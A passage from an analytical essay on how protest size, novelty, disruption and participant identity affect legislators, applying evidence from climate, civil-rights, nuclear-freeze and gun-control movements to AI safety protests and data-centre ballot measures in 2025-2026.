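Only numbers and unity affected all three outcomes, and their effects are too close to say which mattered more. Average willingness to act was 5.3 when all four features were strong and 4.2 when all four were weak.

These differences are small compared with those between the politicians themselves. Specialists in asylum policy were 2.3 points more willing to act than their colleagues, about five times the effect of the larger crowd. Even so, politicians of the left and right responded to the protests in much the same way. AI is still a fairly new issue, and Wouters and Walgrave think that protests on newer issues might have larger effects, because politicians have had less time to settle their views.

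The experiment can't separate the effect of surprise from the effect of "numbers", because the larger crowd in the reports was also larger than expected and the smaller one was smaller than expected. No politician saw a report in which 500 people came when none were expected, or one in which 5,000 regular protesters came as usual.

The politicians also gave opinions and said what they would consider doing, such as asking a question in parliament. Nobody recorded what they did next or how they voted. Because each politician saw two opposite versions in a row, the contrast may have made the differences seem more important than they would in ordinary news coverage.

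### Race and violence

Peaceful marchers in Belgium won more agreement than violent ones but were not clearly better at making politicians willing to act. Duckman, Manekin and colleagues (2025), in *Race, Violence, and the Effectiveness of Protest*, found an even wider gap between approval and response in the United States. They ran parallel experiments on citizens, people connected to civic organisations and public officials. Participants considered scenarios in which protesters were Black or white and did or did not use violent, disruptive tactics.

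People disapproved of violent protests but still became more responsive to the protesters on policy, whatever the protesters' race. They approved less of nonviolent protests by Black people than of those by white people, but only the nonviolent protests by Black people made them more responsive on policy.

Gause's theory could explain the second result. Black Americans may face greater risks when they protest, so officials could take their protest as a sign of a more serious grievance. But officials might also respond because they fear unrest will follow, or because they think Black protesters have a stronger claim to redress. The experiments varied race, which doesn't directly measure how difficult or risky it is to protest.

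As in Belgium, these were reactions to imaginary protests. The result for violence is also a poor guide for AI campaigners, since experiments on backlash suggest that violent tactics can reduce public support for a movement. The finding for white nonviolent protesters may be more relevant to them. If it holds outside the experiment, an orderly march by people officials regard as comfortable could win plenty of approval without changing policy.

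### What different AI protesters would reveal

AI researchers are the clearest example of people with private information. If employees of a leading AI company marched for a pause in AI development, legislators would learn that people who have seen the company's systems up close are worried. A few dozen marchers might be enough to show this. But employees could also show it by resigning publicly or testifying to a committee, and a legislator from a distant farming district would learn very little from the march about the voters there.

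Workers who have lost their jobs to AI fit Gause's theory better, although people without jobs have more free time to protest. Their protests would show that AI is causing hardship serious enough to influence votes, but a legislator could respond with unemployment benefits or retraining and leave AI development alone. A crowd of parents might be more surprising. Parents live in every district, and many have to arrange childcare before they can march. But if their main concern is what chatbots tell children, the natural response is an age limit.

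A mixed crowd therefore needs a clear common demand. In the Belgian experiment, having some protesters march for a different cause reduced willingness to act by 0.35 points, almost as much as making the crowd ten times as large increased it. PauseAI's partnership with Pull the Plug roughly doubled the turnout at their February 2026 march. If politicians noticed that half the marchers had other complaints, the loss of unity could easily have outweighed the gain in numbers.

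Voters have the most direct influence over legislators in marginal seats. An MP with a majority of 1,000 loses the seat if 501 voters switch to the runner-up. If 50 constituents unexpectedly march and each represents ten more voters who are ready to switch, that MP could lose, but the same march would not threaten an MP with a majority of 15,000. The threat also depends on the runner-up taking a different position on AI, because otherwise angry voters would gain nothing by switching. Still, Gause found that electoral vulnerability seldom changed the direction of legislators' responses, so protests in safe seats may still have an effect.

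National marches are badly suited to sending this kind of local signal. If a thousand marchers came evenly from Britain's 650 constituencies, each MP would have one or two constituents there, and most MPs would have no way of knowing they had come.

A local group of fifty constituents can also ask their MP to meet a few of them the same afternoon as the protest. Leuschner (2024) argues that policy change becomes more likely if politicians meet protesters, listen to their demands or promote the issue within their own party.

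### Technology workers

If most of the people at an AI march work in technology, their protest may be more convincing. They understand the subject better than most people, and a legislator would expect them to support an industry that pays them well. Those who work for AI companies may lose their jobs or damage their careers by marching, and a pause could reduce the value of any shares they own. A march by 200 of them would be surprising in Lohmann's sense and costly in Gause's.

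The opposite answer is that AI safety protesters are an unrepresentative group who live in a few cities and have money and flexible working hours, so a Saturday march takes little sacrifice. If a legislator thinks they have worried about AI for years and would march regardless, they are extremists in Lohmann's sense, and the legislator won't count them when judging the size of the protest. Even someone on hunger strike outside an AI company, though clearly sincere, tells a legislator little about anybody else if the legislator already regarded that person as a committed activist.

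I think both answers are right, because they concern different things a legislator might want to know. When employees of AI companies risk their jobs to protest, their protest is good evidence that AI is dangerous. A protest by web developers from other firms is much weaker evidence, and neither protest shows that ordinary voters care. Most legislators would probably want evidence of both danger and voter concern before risking a vote for a pause.

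Politicians also have to justify giving in to protesters. Leuschner (2024) argues in a separate paper that protests, unlike elections, give politicians no mandate, so they are more likely to respond to demands close to what they already want. An MP who had never supported regulating AI would find it awkward to cite a protest by well-paid programmers as the reason for starting to.

The Belgian experiment gives only weak grounds for expecting that recruiting a more varied crowd would help. Besides Tilly's four features, Wouters and Walgrave varied whether the marchers were mainly asylum seekers or included a wide range of associations and sympathetic Belgians, and this had no significant effect on the politicians. But asylum seekers are the people most directly affected by asylum policy, so politicians may have thought the marchers needed no one else to vouch for them. Technology workers asking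 for limits on AI on behalf of the whole population might benefit more from marching with nurses and parents.

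## Whether repeated, novel or disruptive protests do more than one large march

A group with 1,000 supporters could hold one march of 1,000, hold ten marches of 100, or send ten people to block an entrance. These choices differ in frequency (how often the group protests), novelty (how unfamiliar the form of protest or the participants are) and disruption (how much the protest interrupts normal life).

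Repetition, novelty and disruption are different things, but they are easy to confuse because a new campaign of blockades involves all three. The fiftieth blockade still holds up traffic but is no longer novel, and a silent vigil by AI researchers would be novel without inconveniencing anybody.

### School strikes in Germany

The best evidence on frequent protest comes from Fridays for Future, a movement in which pupils skipped school, mostly on Fridays, to demand climate action. In *The relationship between the youth-led "Fridays for Future" climate movement and voting*, Fabel, Flückiger and colleagues (2024) counted 3,906 protests in Germany in 2019, on 186 different days. Headcounts were often missing, so they used mobile phone data to estimate each county's participation from how far journeys to places with a strike that day exceeded the usual number.

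They then compared participation with the change in the vote for the Green Party. In counties where participation was one standard deviation higher, the Greens gained 0.76 percentage points more, on an average share of 15.4%. When they used rain on the day of the first global strike, 15 March 2019, as an instrumental variable, the estimate fell to 0.43 points. That estimate is barely distinguishable from zero and depends on a statistical model that allows for links between neighbouring counties. The standard version of the rain method gave 2.3 points, but was too uncertain to rule out no effect.

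A survey suggested that the strikes won votes because children persuaded their parents. Where participation was higher, more parents said they intended to switch to the Greens, but people without children showed no clear change. A march of adults for an AI pause couldn't win votes this way.

Politicians also responded, at least on Twitter. On days when more people in a district were striking, its member of parliament devoted a larger share of their tweets to climate change, an increase of 0.4 percentage points, or 7% of the average. Green members, who were already allies of the strikers, reacted more than twice as strongly as members of other parties.

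German members of parliament whose districts had held several climate strikes on 15 March 2019 talked more about environmental policy in parliamentary debates over the next ten weeks than members whose districts had held none. A single strike made no clear difference. *Does protest influence political speech?* (Barrie, Fleming and Rowan, 2023) analysed about 2.4 million tweets and 150,000 parliamentary speech records from 2017 to 2019, and found that local climate protests led British MPs to say more about the climate online but not in Parliament. Tweeting is about the easiest response a politician can give, and none of this research examined whether protests changed how politicians voted.

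### Does the tenth protest add as much as the first?

Fabel and colleagues added up participation over the whole period before each election, so their results can't show whether repeated protests do more than one large one. A county where 1,000 people joined one strike got the same score as a county where 100 people joined each of ten strikes.

The political scientist António Valentim, in *Repeated Exposure and Protest Outcomes*, used difference-in-differences to compare places in Germany with and without strikes. He found that the Greens gained where strikes took place and gained more where they were repeated. Laffan, Mallock and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Climate-Based Natural Disasters*, put the gain at 2 to 2.5 percentage points, with larger effects in places that had up to 15 strikes. According to Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026*, each additional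 strike added roughly half a point. The fund pays for climate protests, so it has an interest in the answer.

The figure of half a point per strike is an average. Ten strikes would win the same five points in total if the first won two points and the other nine won a third of a point each. Places that held 15 strikes probably also had active Green supporters, and the Greens were probably gaining there anyway. The research is reasonable evidence that a series of protests does more than a single one, but it doesn't show that the tenth protest adds as much as the first.

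Research on political messages gives some reason to expect diminishing returns from repeated protests. In *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion*, 2,588 people saw either one or three messages about climate change. The effect of three messages lasted longer than the effect of one, but this advantage soon faded. The experiment followed people for up to ten weeks, much less than the usual time between a protest and an election.

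The evidence that repeated protests influence legislators is weaker. Gillion estimated a small effect on Congress, and assumed that each protest counts equally. In Wouters and Walgrave's experiment, hearing that a march was one of a series didn't clearly make Belgian politicians more willing to act.

Repeated protests also let everyone see when a movement is shrinking. Clean Energy Wire's *Fridays for Future pre-election climate protest in Berlin attracts far fewer participants* reported that 2,000 to 3,000 people joined a strike before the 2025 German election, compared with about 20,000 before the 2021 election. The turnout was well above the 1,000 or so that police had expected, but the headline compared it with 2021. An AI group that draws 1,000 people once and 400 the next time may face the same comparison, even if 400 would have been a record a year earlier.

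### Novelty and the news

Most protests never reach the news. In *How Events Enter the Public Sphere* (1999), Pamela Oliver and Daniel Myers compared a year of police records from a small American city with its local newspapers. The papers covered 32% of the 382 public events, and favoured those that were large, took place in central locations or involved conflict. In *Images of Protest* (1996), McCarthy, McPhail and Smith made a similar comparison for demonstrations in Washington and found that the best predictors of coverage were the size of the demonstration and whether the media were already interested in its subject.

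That second finding is encouraging for AI campaigners, because their subject is in the news every day. An editor who covered the first hunger strike outside an AI company might plausibly pass over the fifth, but neither study measured novelty.

The German strikes partly contradict the idea that the press loses interest in repeated protests. Fabel and colleagues found that local newspapers published about 9% more articles mentioning climate change after days of high participation. The average paper ran 590 more such articles in 2019 than in 2018, and papers in areas with one standard deviation more participation ran another 128. Frequent strikes were therefore associated with more coverage over a whole year, whereas public interest in most of the American protest waves faded within about two weeks. However, some of the articles were reports of the strikes themselves, and the researchers didn't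 compare coverage of early and later strikes.

Most of the strikers were also under 25 and protesting for the first time, according to The Loop, a political science blog. This makes it impossible to say how much of the movement's success came from striking every week and how much from the surprise of seeing schoolchildren do it.

There is no direct evidence that novelty changes how legislators vote. The closest is Johansen's work on surprising turnout, which covers autocracies. Lohmann's theory also gives no reason to think that an unusual form of protest is enough. If a familiar group of activists dresses as robots, the same people are still protesting, and the costumes can help only by getting them noticed.

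### Disruption and attention

Disruption can get a very small group noticed. Last Generation, a German climate group, blocked roads and sprayed buildings with orange paint in 2022 and 2023. Streyczek (2025), in *Disruptive Activism and Environmental Policy Support*, counted 619 of its protests. The median size, where known, was ten people. News outlets usually reported the protests the same day. Climate Matters' *Study of the Month* describes a comparison of German Twitter debates about Last Generation and Fridays for Future, in which disruptive protests drew much more engagement but also deepened polarisation.

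The subject of news coverage can matter more than the amount. The best-known evidence for this is Omar Wasow's research on Black-led protests in the United States in the 1960s. According to a summary by PoliSciData, a website for teaching political statistics, nonviolent protests brought favourable coverage of civil rights, especially when police or vigilantes attacked the protesters. In nearby counties, the Democratic share of the presidential vote was 1.6% to 2.5% higher. When protesters were violent, the news stories and speeches that followed were about crime and order. Wasow estimated that the violence moved between 1.5% and 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans in 1968, possibly enough to decide the election.

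Wasow compared violent protests with nonviolent ones, but didn't compare disruptive protests with orderly ones. A lunch-counter sit-in, for example, was nonviolent but stopped the restaurant from serving customers. The research is therefore a strong reason to avoid riots, but it isn't evidence against peacefully blocking the door of an AI company.

The protests of the 1960s are weak evidence that disruption would help AI safety campaigners. Coverage then was most sympathetic when the authorities beat people who weren't fighting back, whereas police in San Francisco or London are more likely to carry protesters away and charge them with a minor offence. The political scientist Ryan Enos warned more generally in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that the 1960s were a time of exceptional racial tension and that the riots were far more destructive than anything comparable today.

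### Support for the group and for its moderate allies

Extreme tactics usually make the groups that use them less popular. *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments in which people considered protests for causes including animal rights and opposition to abortion. Participants supported a movement less if it blocked a highway or vandalised property than if it protested more moderately. They tended to think such actions immoral, and so felt they had less in common with the activists.

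A disruptive group may still help other organisations that share its cause. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about climate change. People supported a moderate group more if they also learned about a radical one in the same movement. The radical group's tactics produced this effect by making the moderates look reasonable in comparison, but a more radical agenda alone did not produce it.

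These findings are compatible because one is about the group that blocks the road and the other is about a less disruptive ally. The ally benefits only if the public can tell the two groups apart.

In November 2022, members of Just Stop Oil, a group that opposed new oil and gas projects, stopped traffic on several days by climbing gantries over the M25 motorway around London. For *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024), Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, including James Özden of Social Change Lab, surveyed more than 1,400 people before and after the protests. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, an established environmental charity. This fits the laboratory experiments, but people who started paying attention to climate news that month might have warmed to Friends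 of the Earth anyway.

Özden also objects that the experiments on extreme tactics in *Feinberg et al., 2020* show every participant a protest, whereas outside the laboratory far more people hear about a blockade than about an orderly march. A march that 100,000 people heard about would gain 2,000 supporters if it won over 2% of them. A blockade that five million people heard about would gain 5,000 even if it won over only 0.1%.

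The argument works only if seeing a blockade makes the average viewer more supportive. If one viewer in a thousand turns against the cause instead, the extra publicity loses it 5,000 people. Özden is right that the experiments leave out attention, but attention can also make a backlash larger.

### Support for the policy

Feinberg and colleagues found that extreme tactics reduced support for the movement's cause in five of their six experiments, even though someone can dislike the people blocking a road and still agree with them about oil.

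Most research on real or realistic climate protests has found neither this backlash nor any gain. Streyczek compared Germans interviewed in the two weeks before a Last Generation protest in their area with those interviewed in the two weeks after, and with people in areas that had no protest. Support for the Greens was 1.3 percentage points higher afterwards, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about five points to a rise of about seven. Only 13% of the sample preferred the Greens, so the result doesn't rule out a large loss of support.

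Streyczek also had to leave out any protest that took place within 14 days of another in the same city, which left 29. This excluded most of the group's protests in Berlin, where it was active on 53 days in 2022, so we can learn very little from the result about a sustained campaign of disruption. Support for the Greens and worry about the environment rose a day or two before the protests, probably because the public and the activists were reacting to the same news. A cruder before-and-after comparison could therefore have misjudged the protests' effect.

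Other studies also found little effect. Streyczek cites research on road blockades by environmental activists in England that found no effect. Mannoni ran an experiment in Italy on protests that target works of art, and found mostly no change in either direction. Climate Emergency Fund describes a study in which disruptive protests didn't reduce concern about the climate in any part of the population. The backlash in Feinberg and colleagues' experiments may fade quickly outside the laboratory, or the field studies may be too imprecise to detect it.

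Politicians seem less forgiving of disruption than these results suggest. Leuschner (2024), in *Experimental Evidence from Belgium on Local Politicians’ Engagement with Protests*, asked 1,003 local politicians to imagine a protest about housing in their own municipality. In some versions the protesters chanted peacefully, and in others a few squatted in an abandoned house and disturbed the neighbours. The politicians were more willing to listen to the peaceful protesters, meet them and raise the issue within their party. The disruption was fairly mild, and the average difference was a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

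Leuschner also varied the size of the protest, from ten people to 500. The larger crowd made politicians more likely to raise the issue with party colleagues and to want police at the scene, but not clearly more likely to listen to the protesters or meet them. If that holds for AI, ten polite constituents may be about as likely to get a meeting with a local politician as 500 are.

Left-wing politicians were as willing to listen to the squatters as to the peaceful protesters. Leuschner suggests they assumed the squatters were left-wing voters, and so possibly their own supporters. Politicians who already distrust the AI industry might be similarly willing to listen to activists who block an AI company's entrance, but those politicians need the least persuading.

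### Hunger strikes, blockades and a mock trial

AI campaigners have tried several of these tactics. In September 2025 the activist Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco that lasted about a month. Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet began one outside Google DeepMind in London a few days later. Trazzi stopped after about a week for medical reasons, and Sheremet after just over two weeks. Hunger strikes are novel and hard on the striker, but they disrupt very little, and disruption was the main cause of backlash in the experiments.

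Three people attracted international coverage from technology and business publications, at a time when PauseAI UK's protests drew a few dozen people. Neither company agreed to the three protesters' demands. Google DeepMind gave reporters a general statement that safety was a priority.

The London strikers had asked Demis Hassabis to say that Google DeepMind would stop developing more powerful models if the other leading companies did too. By February 2026 Hassabis had backed a pause in principle, which is close to what they wanted. The strike may have helped put the question to him, but PauseAI's open letter and growing public concern may have helped too. In March the marchers in San Francisco made the same conditional demand of every leading company, so the demand at least outlasted the strike. There is no sign that the strike changed any legislator's position.

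Stop AI, a separate group from Stop the AI Race, has relied more on disruption. Its members repeatedly blocked the entrance to OpenAI's San Francisco offices in 2024 and 2025, and police arrested several of them. Its most widely reported moment was probably in November 2025, when an investigator from the public defender's office representing the activists walked on stage during a public talk and handed a subpoena to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. This was much less familiar to the public than a blockade.

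OpenAI's clearest response came later that month, when it told staff in San Francisco to stay inside after reports of a threat from someone previously associated with Stop AI. The group said it was committed to nonviolence, but one person's alleged threat shifted coverage from the danger of AI to the danger from activists, much as violence in the 1960s shifted coverage towards crime.

One PauseAI protest had a more promising follow-up. In June 2025 a few dozen people held a mock trial outside Google DeepMind's London office, with a judge and jury, and accused the company of breaking its promises on safety testing. The trial gave reporters something to photograph and a specific complaint to write about. Two months later PauseAI made the same complaint in its open letter to Hassabis. Politicians might have signed the letter without the trial, since PauseAI was approaching them anyway, but the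 trial had at least already made the complaint public.

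## Whether findings from other movements apply to AI policy

Whether the evidence from other movements applies to AI depends on what the protesters want. Limits on data centres resemble the local environmental causes that campaigners have often won. An AI pause is more like nuclear arms control, because no country can deliver it alone and both national security and a great deal of money are at stake. About a million Americans marched for a freeze on nuclear weapons in 1982, a thousand times the turnout of the largest AI safety march, but did not win a freeze.

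Mass marches may also matter less for AI than findings from other movements suggest. Local groups blocked data centres in dozens of American towns in 2026, and three states have passed laws on advanced AI, all without big crowds.

### What is unusual about AI policy

Public concern about AI is wide but may not be deep. In an NBC exit poll at the November midterm elections, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). But the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI in a survey reported by EconoTimes (2026, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*). The economy, healthcare and the war with Iran led Gallup's list of voters' priorities (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*).

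These results are compatible, because a voter can call five issues major and still rank AI fifth. The exit poll also asked about AI and data centres together, so a voter angry about electricity bills counted the same as one who feared extinction. A legislator therefore can't learn from the poll how many votes depend on AI safety.

The parties have not yet divided over most AI issues. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) scored every member of Congress from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster), and the two parties' averages were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security. They were far apart only on data centres, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. This should help AI safety campaigners, since legislators of either party can support them without opposing their own party. It may not last, because Democrats' lead on data centres gives them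 a reason to keep that issue to themselves. Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on advertising against data centres, and NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) described a poll for an advocacy group that gave the party a 21-point advantage on the issue among battleground voters.

Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* reported that by March 2026, political action committees that favour AI had raised almost $200 million, more than twice as much as those that favour regulation. Yet *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) found that the pro-AI committees struggled to turn spending into victories. Money probably buys more influence over a technical bill that few voters have heard of than over a data centre near people's homes.

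AI protesters' demands are also hard to write into law. A pause requires a definition of which systems are too powerful, a way to measure them and someone to check compliance. Protesters don't always agree on a demand. In March, about three dozen people gathered at OpenAI's headquarters after the company agreed to supply AI to the US military. Platformer's reporter heard complaints about surveillance, autonomous weapons, water use, billionaires and human extinction, and wondered whether the group was a coalition at all.

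A pause on AI development also needs other countries to agree, unlike a city's ban on data centres. A government that pauses alone has to answer the objection that a rival will go ahead.

If the warnings from inside the AI companies are right, there may also be little time to change AI policy. Protests that work slowly, as the Tea Party rallies and Earth Day seem to have, could succeed too late to matter.

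### The nuclear freeze

The nuclear freeze campaign is the closest precedent for an AI pause. It asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, on condition that both did so. The demand was simple enough to fit on a placard, and because it was conditional, supporters could answer the objection that America would be disarming alone. Stop the AI Race makes the same kind of conditional demand of AI companies.

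On 12 June 1982, an estimated one million people, about 0.4% of the US population, marched in New York. *Useless Protest?* (Giugni, 2007) calls this march probably the largest demonstration ever.

Congress soon took up the demand. In August 1982 the House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by 204 to 202. That autumn, voters approved freeze measures in nine of the ten states that held referendums, and the Democrats gained about 26 House seats in the midterm elections. In May 1983 the House passed a freeze resolution by 278 to 149.

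The margin therefore moved by 131 votes in nine months. The new Democratic seats can account for at most 52 of those, which means many sitting members must have changed sides. But the 1983 text was weaker, since the freeze would lapse if cuts in weapons didn't follow. Members could also expect the Republican Senate to reject it, so they risked little by voting yes. Later in May, the House voted to fund the MX, a new nuclear missile, and in October the Senate rejected the freeze.

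A march of a million people and a national campaign helped win a recorded vote in one chamber, but did not produce a law. They may have had more influence on President Ronald Reagan. He opened talks on long-range missiles the same month as the march, took a softer tone towards Moscow in 1984, and signed a treaty in 1987 abolishing a class of medium-range missiles. The historian Lawrence Wittner gives the peace movement much of the credit. Others credit Reagan's military build-up, or Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985 and wanted an agreement. Because this is one movement and one treaty, there is no comparison case to help separate these explanations.

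Politicians also took over the campaign's language. Giugni describes how political elites co-opted the freeze movement, and protest then fell as fast as it had risen. The same could happen to AI campaigners if politicians endorse a pause "in principle" but put off setting its terms.

### Protest with and without allies

Giugni tested whether protests by the ecology, anti-nuclear-power, and peace movements changed American policy between 1975 and 1995. Giugni counted protests reported in the Sunday and Monday editions of the *New York Times*, then checked whether more protests in one year were followed by policy changes the next. The policy measures were environmental spending, nuclear power production, permits for new nuclear plants, and defence's share of federal spending.

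Protest alone did not move policy in the direction that any of the three movements wanted. Defence spending grew faster after years with more peace protests, probably because Reagan's build-up caused both the protests and the faster growth.

Giugni found stronger links between protest and policy when protest was combined with two other conditions, supportive statements by politicians and favourable public opinion. For the ecology movement, the combination of all three had a correlation-like coefficient of 0.66 with growth in the Environmental Protection Agency's share of the budget, where zero means no relationship. For the antinuclear movement, protest combined with favourable opinion was followed by slower growth in nuclear power. The peace movement, even with allies, gained only more statements from politicians in favour of peace.

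Giugni argues that some demands are harder to win because other countries limit what a government can do in foreign policy, and because governments guard defence and energy more closely than parks. An AI pause faces both problems, so the comparison with the peace movement is worrying.

The statistics are fragile, though. Each result rests on 20 or fewer yearly observations. Of the 25 coefficients from the tests of combined effects, six passed Giugni's loosest standard, and two or three would be expected to pass by chance. Giugni also multiplied protest by support from politicians without controlling for that support on its own. Politicians' statements alone had a coefficient of 0.37 with the agency's budget, compared with 0.48 when multiplied by protest, so the politicians' support may account for most of the apparent combined effect.

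Giugni counted events and ignored their size, so the million people in New York counted the same as a small rally. The study therefore can't show whether larger crowds would have done better. It does give some reason to think that a movement without allies in government will struggle however often it protests.

Research on gun policy gives more reason to think that protests can influence legislatures. After a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida, in February 2018, students organised the March for Our Lives. Estimates of the crowd in Washington range from 200,000 to more than 800,000, according to EBSCO's *March for Our Lives (event)*. *Protest and State Policy Agendas* (Sato and Haselswerdt, 2022) compared monthly records of marches with the progress of gun bills in all 50 states from 2017 to 2019. Marches for gun control were associated with a greater chance that gun-control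 bills would advance and become law, but they didn't seem to stop states from loosening other gun laws. Marches for gun rights had no similar success and may have provoked legislators to act against their cause.

Gethin and Pons found that the same wave of protest had no consistent effect on public opinion. Both findings could be right if state legislators learned from the marches how much existing supporters of gun control cared. However, a shooting can also lead legislators to act without any protest. Research on about 20,000 gun bills from 1990 to 2014, described in The Fulcrum, found that state legislatures take up more gun bills after a mass shooting. Monthly data can't fully separate the effect of the marches from the effect of the outrage that led people to join them, and the states where people marched were probably the ones where gun control was already close to winning a majority.

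A similar doubt applies to Brookings' *Protest changes policy when communities stay organized* (2026), which argues that protest changes policy when organisers sustain it and combine it with lobbying. Nearly 80% of police accountability bills passed in some states, and less than 2% in others. Brookings links the difference to organised campaigning but also notes that much depends on which party controls the legislature.

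The main lesson of the gun marches for AI policy may be about timing. The marches followed the Parkland shooting, which gave protesters a shared grievance, a date and a set of bills that legislators already understood, whereas AI safety campaigners are warning about a disaster that hasn't happened.

### Why opponents of data centres won

On 3 November 2026, American voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. The measures were spread across ten states, with 21 in Ohio, and the only exception was in the town of Harwood, North Dakota, according to CNBC figures quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). They ranged from bans and temporary halts to advisory votes, according to Times Republican's *Voters across the country reject data centers* (2026).

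Protest turnout is a poor explanation for this. About 200 opponents of data centers marched on Virginia's state capitol in February, fewer than joined London's AI march that month. Campaigners worked mainly to get questions onto the ballot. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that more than half of the measures began as citizen initiatives. Conserve Ohio, a bipartisan campaign group, helped ten cities and villages change their charters. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that all ten changes passed, several with more than 70% of the vote.

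Local stakes fit the evidence much better. A data centre can raise electricity bills, use water and make noise, and people nearby know where it will be built. Jamil Davis, who knocked on doors in northern Florida for the group Black Voters Matter, told Mahoney that people brought up utility bills and data centres almost every time. In the NBC exit poll, 76% of voters opposed a new data centre in their own community.

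Public opinion on data centres had shifted quickly. In September 2025, 44% of Americans said they would welcome one nearby, according to a poll reported by Fortune (2025). In 2026, a University of Massachusetts Amherst poll found that only 11% would support one. The two polls asked different questions, which may explain part of the gap.

The direct vote also mattered, because it let this majority make the rule itself. A legislator might share voters' dislike of a data centre and still give way to a developer or a donor. In a referendum, even people who care only a little can vote against it with no extra effort. Mahoney reports that 77% of voters in the local contests rejected data centres, almost exactly the share opposed in the national exit poll. The campaigns may therefore have won by putting the question to a vote, without needing to change many minds. The local and national figures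 are only loosely comparable, since residents presumably organised votes where they expected to win.

Two other cases help to separate the effect of a direct vote from the effect of the stakes. The freeze campaign won nine of ten state referendums in 1982, but those votes were advisory and the federal government still controlled weapons policy. A direct vote has much less effect when the voters can't carry out the decision. In Texas, a politician acted without a referendum. On 21 September, six weeks before an election against Gina Hinojosa, who had blamed him for the speed of data centre construction, Governor Greg Abbott told the state's environmental regulator to halt data centre permits. He lost the election. Ruddock cautions that one issue rarely decides a statewide race, but an incumbent who reverses course that close to polling day has probably noticed a threat to his re-election.

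Voters in Piqua, an Ohio city of 20,000 where Meta plans a billion-dollar data centre, removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed the project.

Newsweek reported that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it published were AI boosters. Judging whether supporting AI made any of them lose would require knowing how many of the Republicans who kept their seats were also boosters.

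AI safety campaigners can copy only part of this success, because the risk of human extinction isn't tied to a local building site or a higher electricity bill, and no town can impose a global pause by vote. Campaigners could oppose data centres as a way to slow AI down, and Goldman Sachs estimates that states likely to restrict them hold about 45% of planned American capacity. But companies can build elsewhere, and politicians can address local complaints without restricting AI development. Republicans in Congress tried to do this before the election with a bill to stop households paying for the power grid upgrades that data centres need. It failed, but a future version could satisfy many of the people who voted in November.

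### AI laws passed without marches

Three states have passed laws on the most advanced AI systems without a mass march in support. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, imposes similar duties from January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 followed in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster described it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers.

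In 2025, when the first two passed, even London's AI safety protests drew only a few dozen people. The history of the California law suggests that legislators responded to other influences. State senator Scott Wiener got a stricter bill, SB 1047, through the legislature in 2024. Technology companies fought it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it but asked a group of academics to advise the state. Their report recommended more transparency. Wiener then wrote a narrower bill along those lines, Anthropic endorsed it, and Newsom signed it.

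The process was similar in New York. Assembly member Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes got a bill through the legislature in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's law. Two large states had already written most of the text by the time Illinois acted, which must have made Illinois's task easier.

In California and New York, a committed legislator, a respectable source of advice and at least some acceptance from industry seem to have been enough to change policy without protests. This fits Giugni's emphasis on allies inside government.

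The three laws show that disclosure rules can pass without large protests, but stronger rules may still need them. All three mostly make companies disclose and check what they are doing, and none stops a company from training a more powerful system. In 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which asked for more, and a pause would cost the industry far more than that bill would have. A crowd of 50,000 in Sacramento might have persuaded him to sign it, or he might have vetoed it anyway.

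### Whether a new issue gives small protests more influence

If Wouters and Walgrave are right that protest has more effect on newer issues, AI protesters may need fewer people than earlier movements did. Most legislators have spent decades forming views on guns or abortion, and their parties and donors expect them to keep those views. On AI safety, the parties in Congress are still close together, and many members have taken few positions they would have to defend. Opinion on AI issues can also change quickly, as it has on data centres. A few dozen constituents who protest early could help set a legislator's first position, which would be easier than changing it later.

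The opposing argument is that small protests will go unnoticed, since most never reach the news. A new issue can make this worse if news outlets have no regular reporter for it and legislators have no staff member. AI already gets a lot of coverage, but that means a march of 300 has to compete with layoffs, lawsuits, elections and the companies' own announcements. Many people who see a placard about AI will assume it is about data centres or jobs. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) found that 27% of American workers worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year.

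The first argument is stronger when the protesters want something small from someone they can reach. After hearing from 50 constituents, an undecided legislator might agree to a meeting, a question in Parliament or support for a disclosure bill, especially if the legislator didn't expect those people to protest. The state laws suggest that some legislators are already receptive to such requests.

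The newness of AI safety as an issue helps protesters much less when they are asking for a pause. A pause would affect economic growth, national security and competition with China, and legislators already have settled views on these even if they have none on AI safety. Nuclear freeze campaigners faced a similar obstacle even with a million people in the street. Protesters at a small march also have no obvious way to reassure legislators that other countries would pause too.

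AI safety will also stop being a new issue. Once the parties take opposing sides on it, as they have on data centres, protests will reach legislators who already know which position their party expects them to take.

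## What AI protests of different sizes could achieve

AI safety marches of the present size can probably win press coverage, meetings and a few sympathetic statements. The movement would need a few hundred times as many people, spread across the country, before there was much reason to expect it to change votes throughout the US Congress. Even several million people might not win an AI pause. These are judgements by analogy, because nobody has measured how an AI protest affects legislators.

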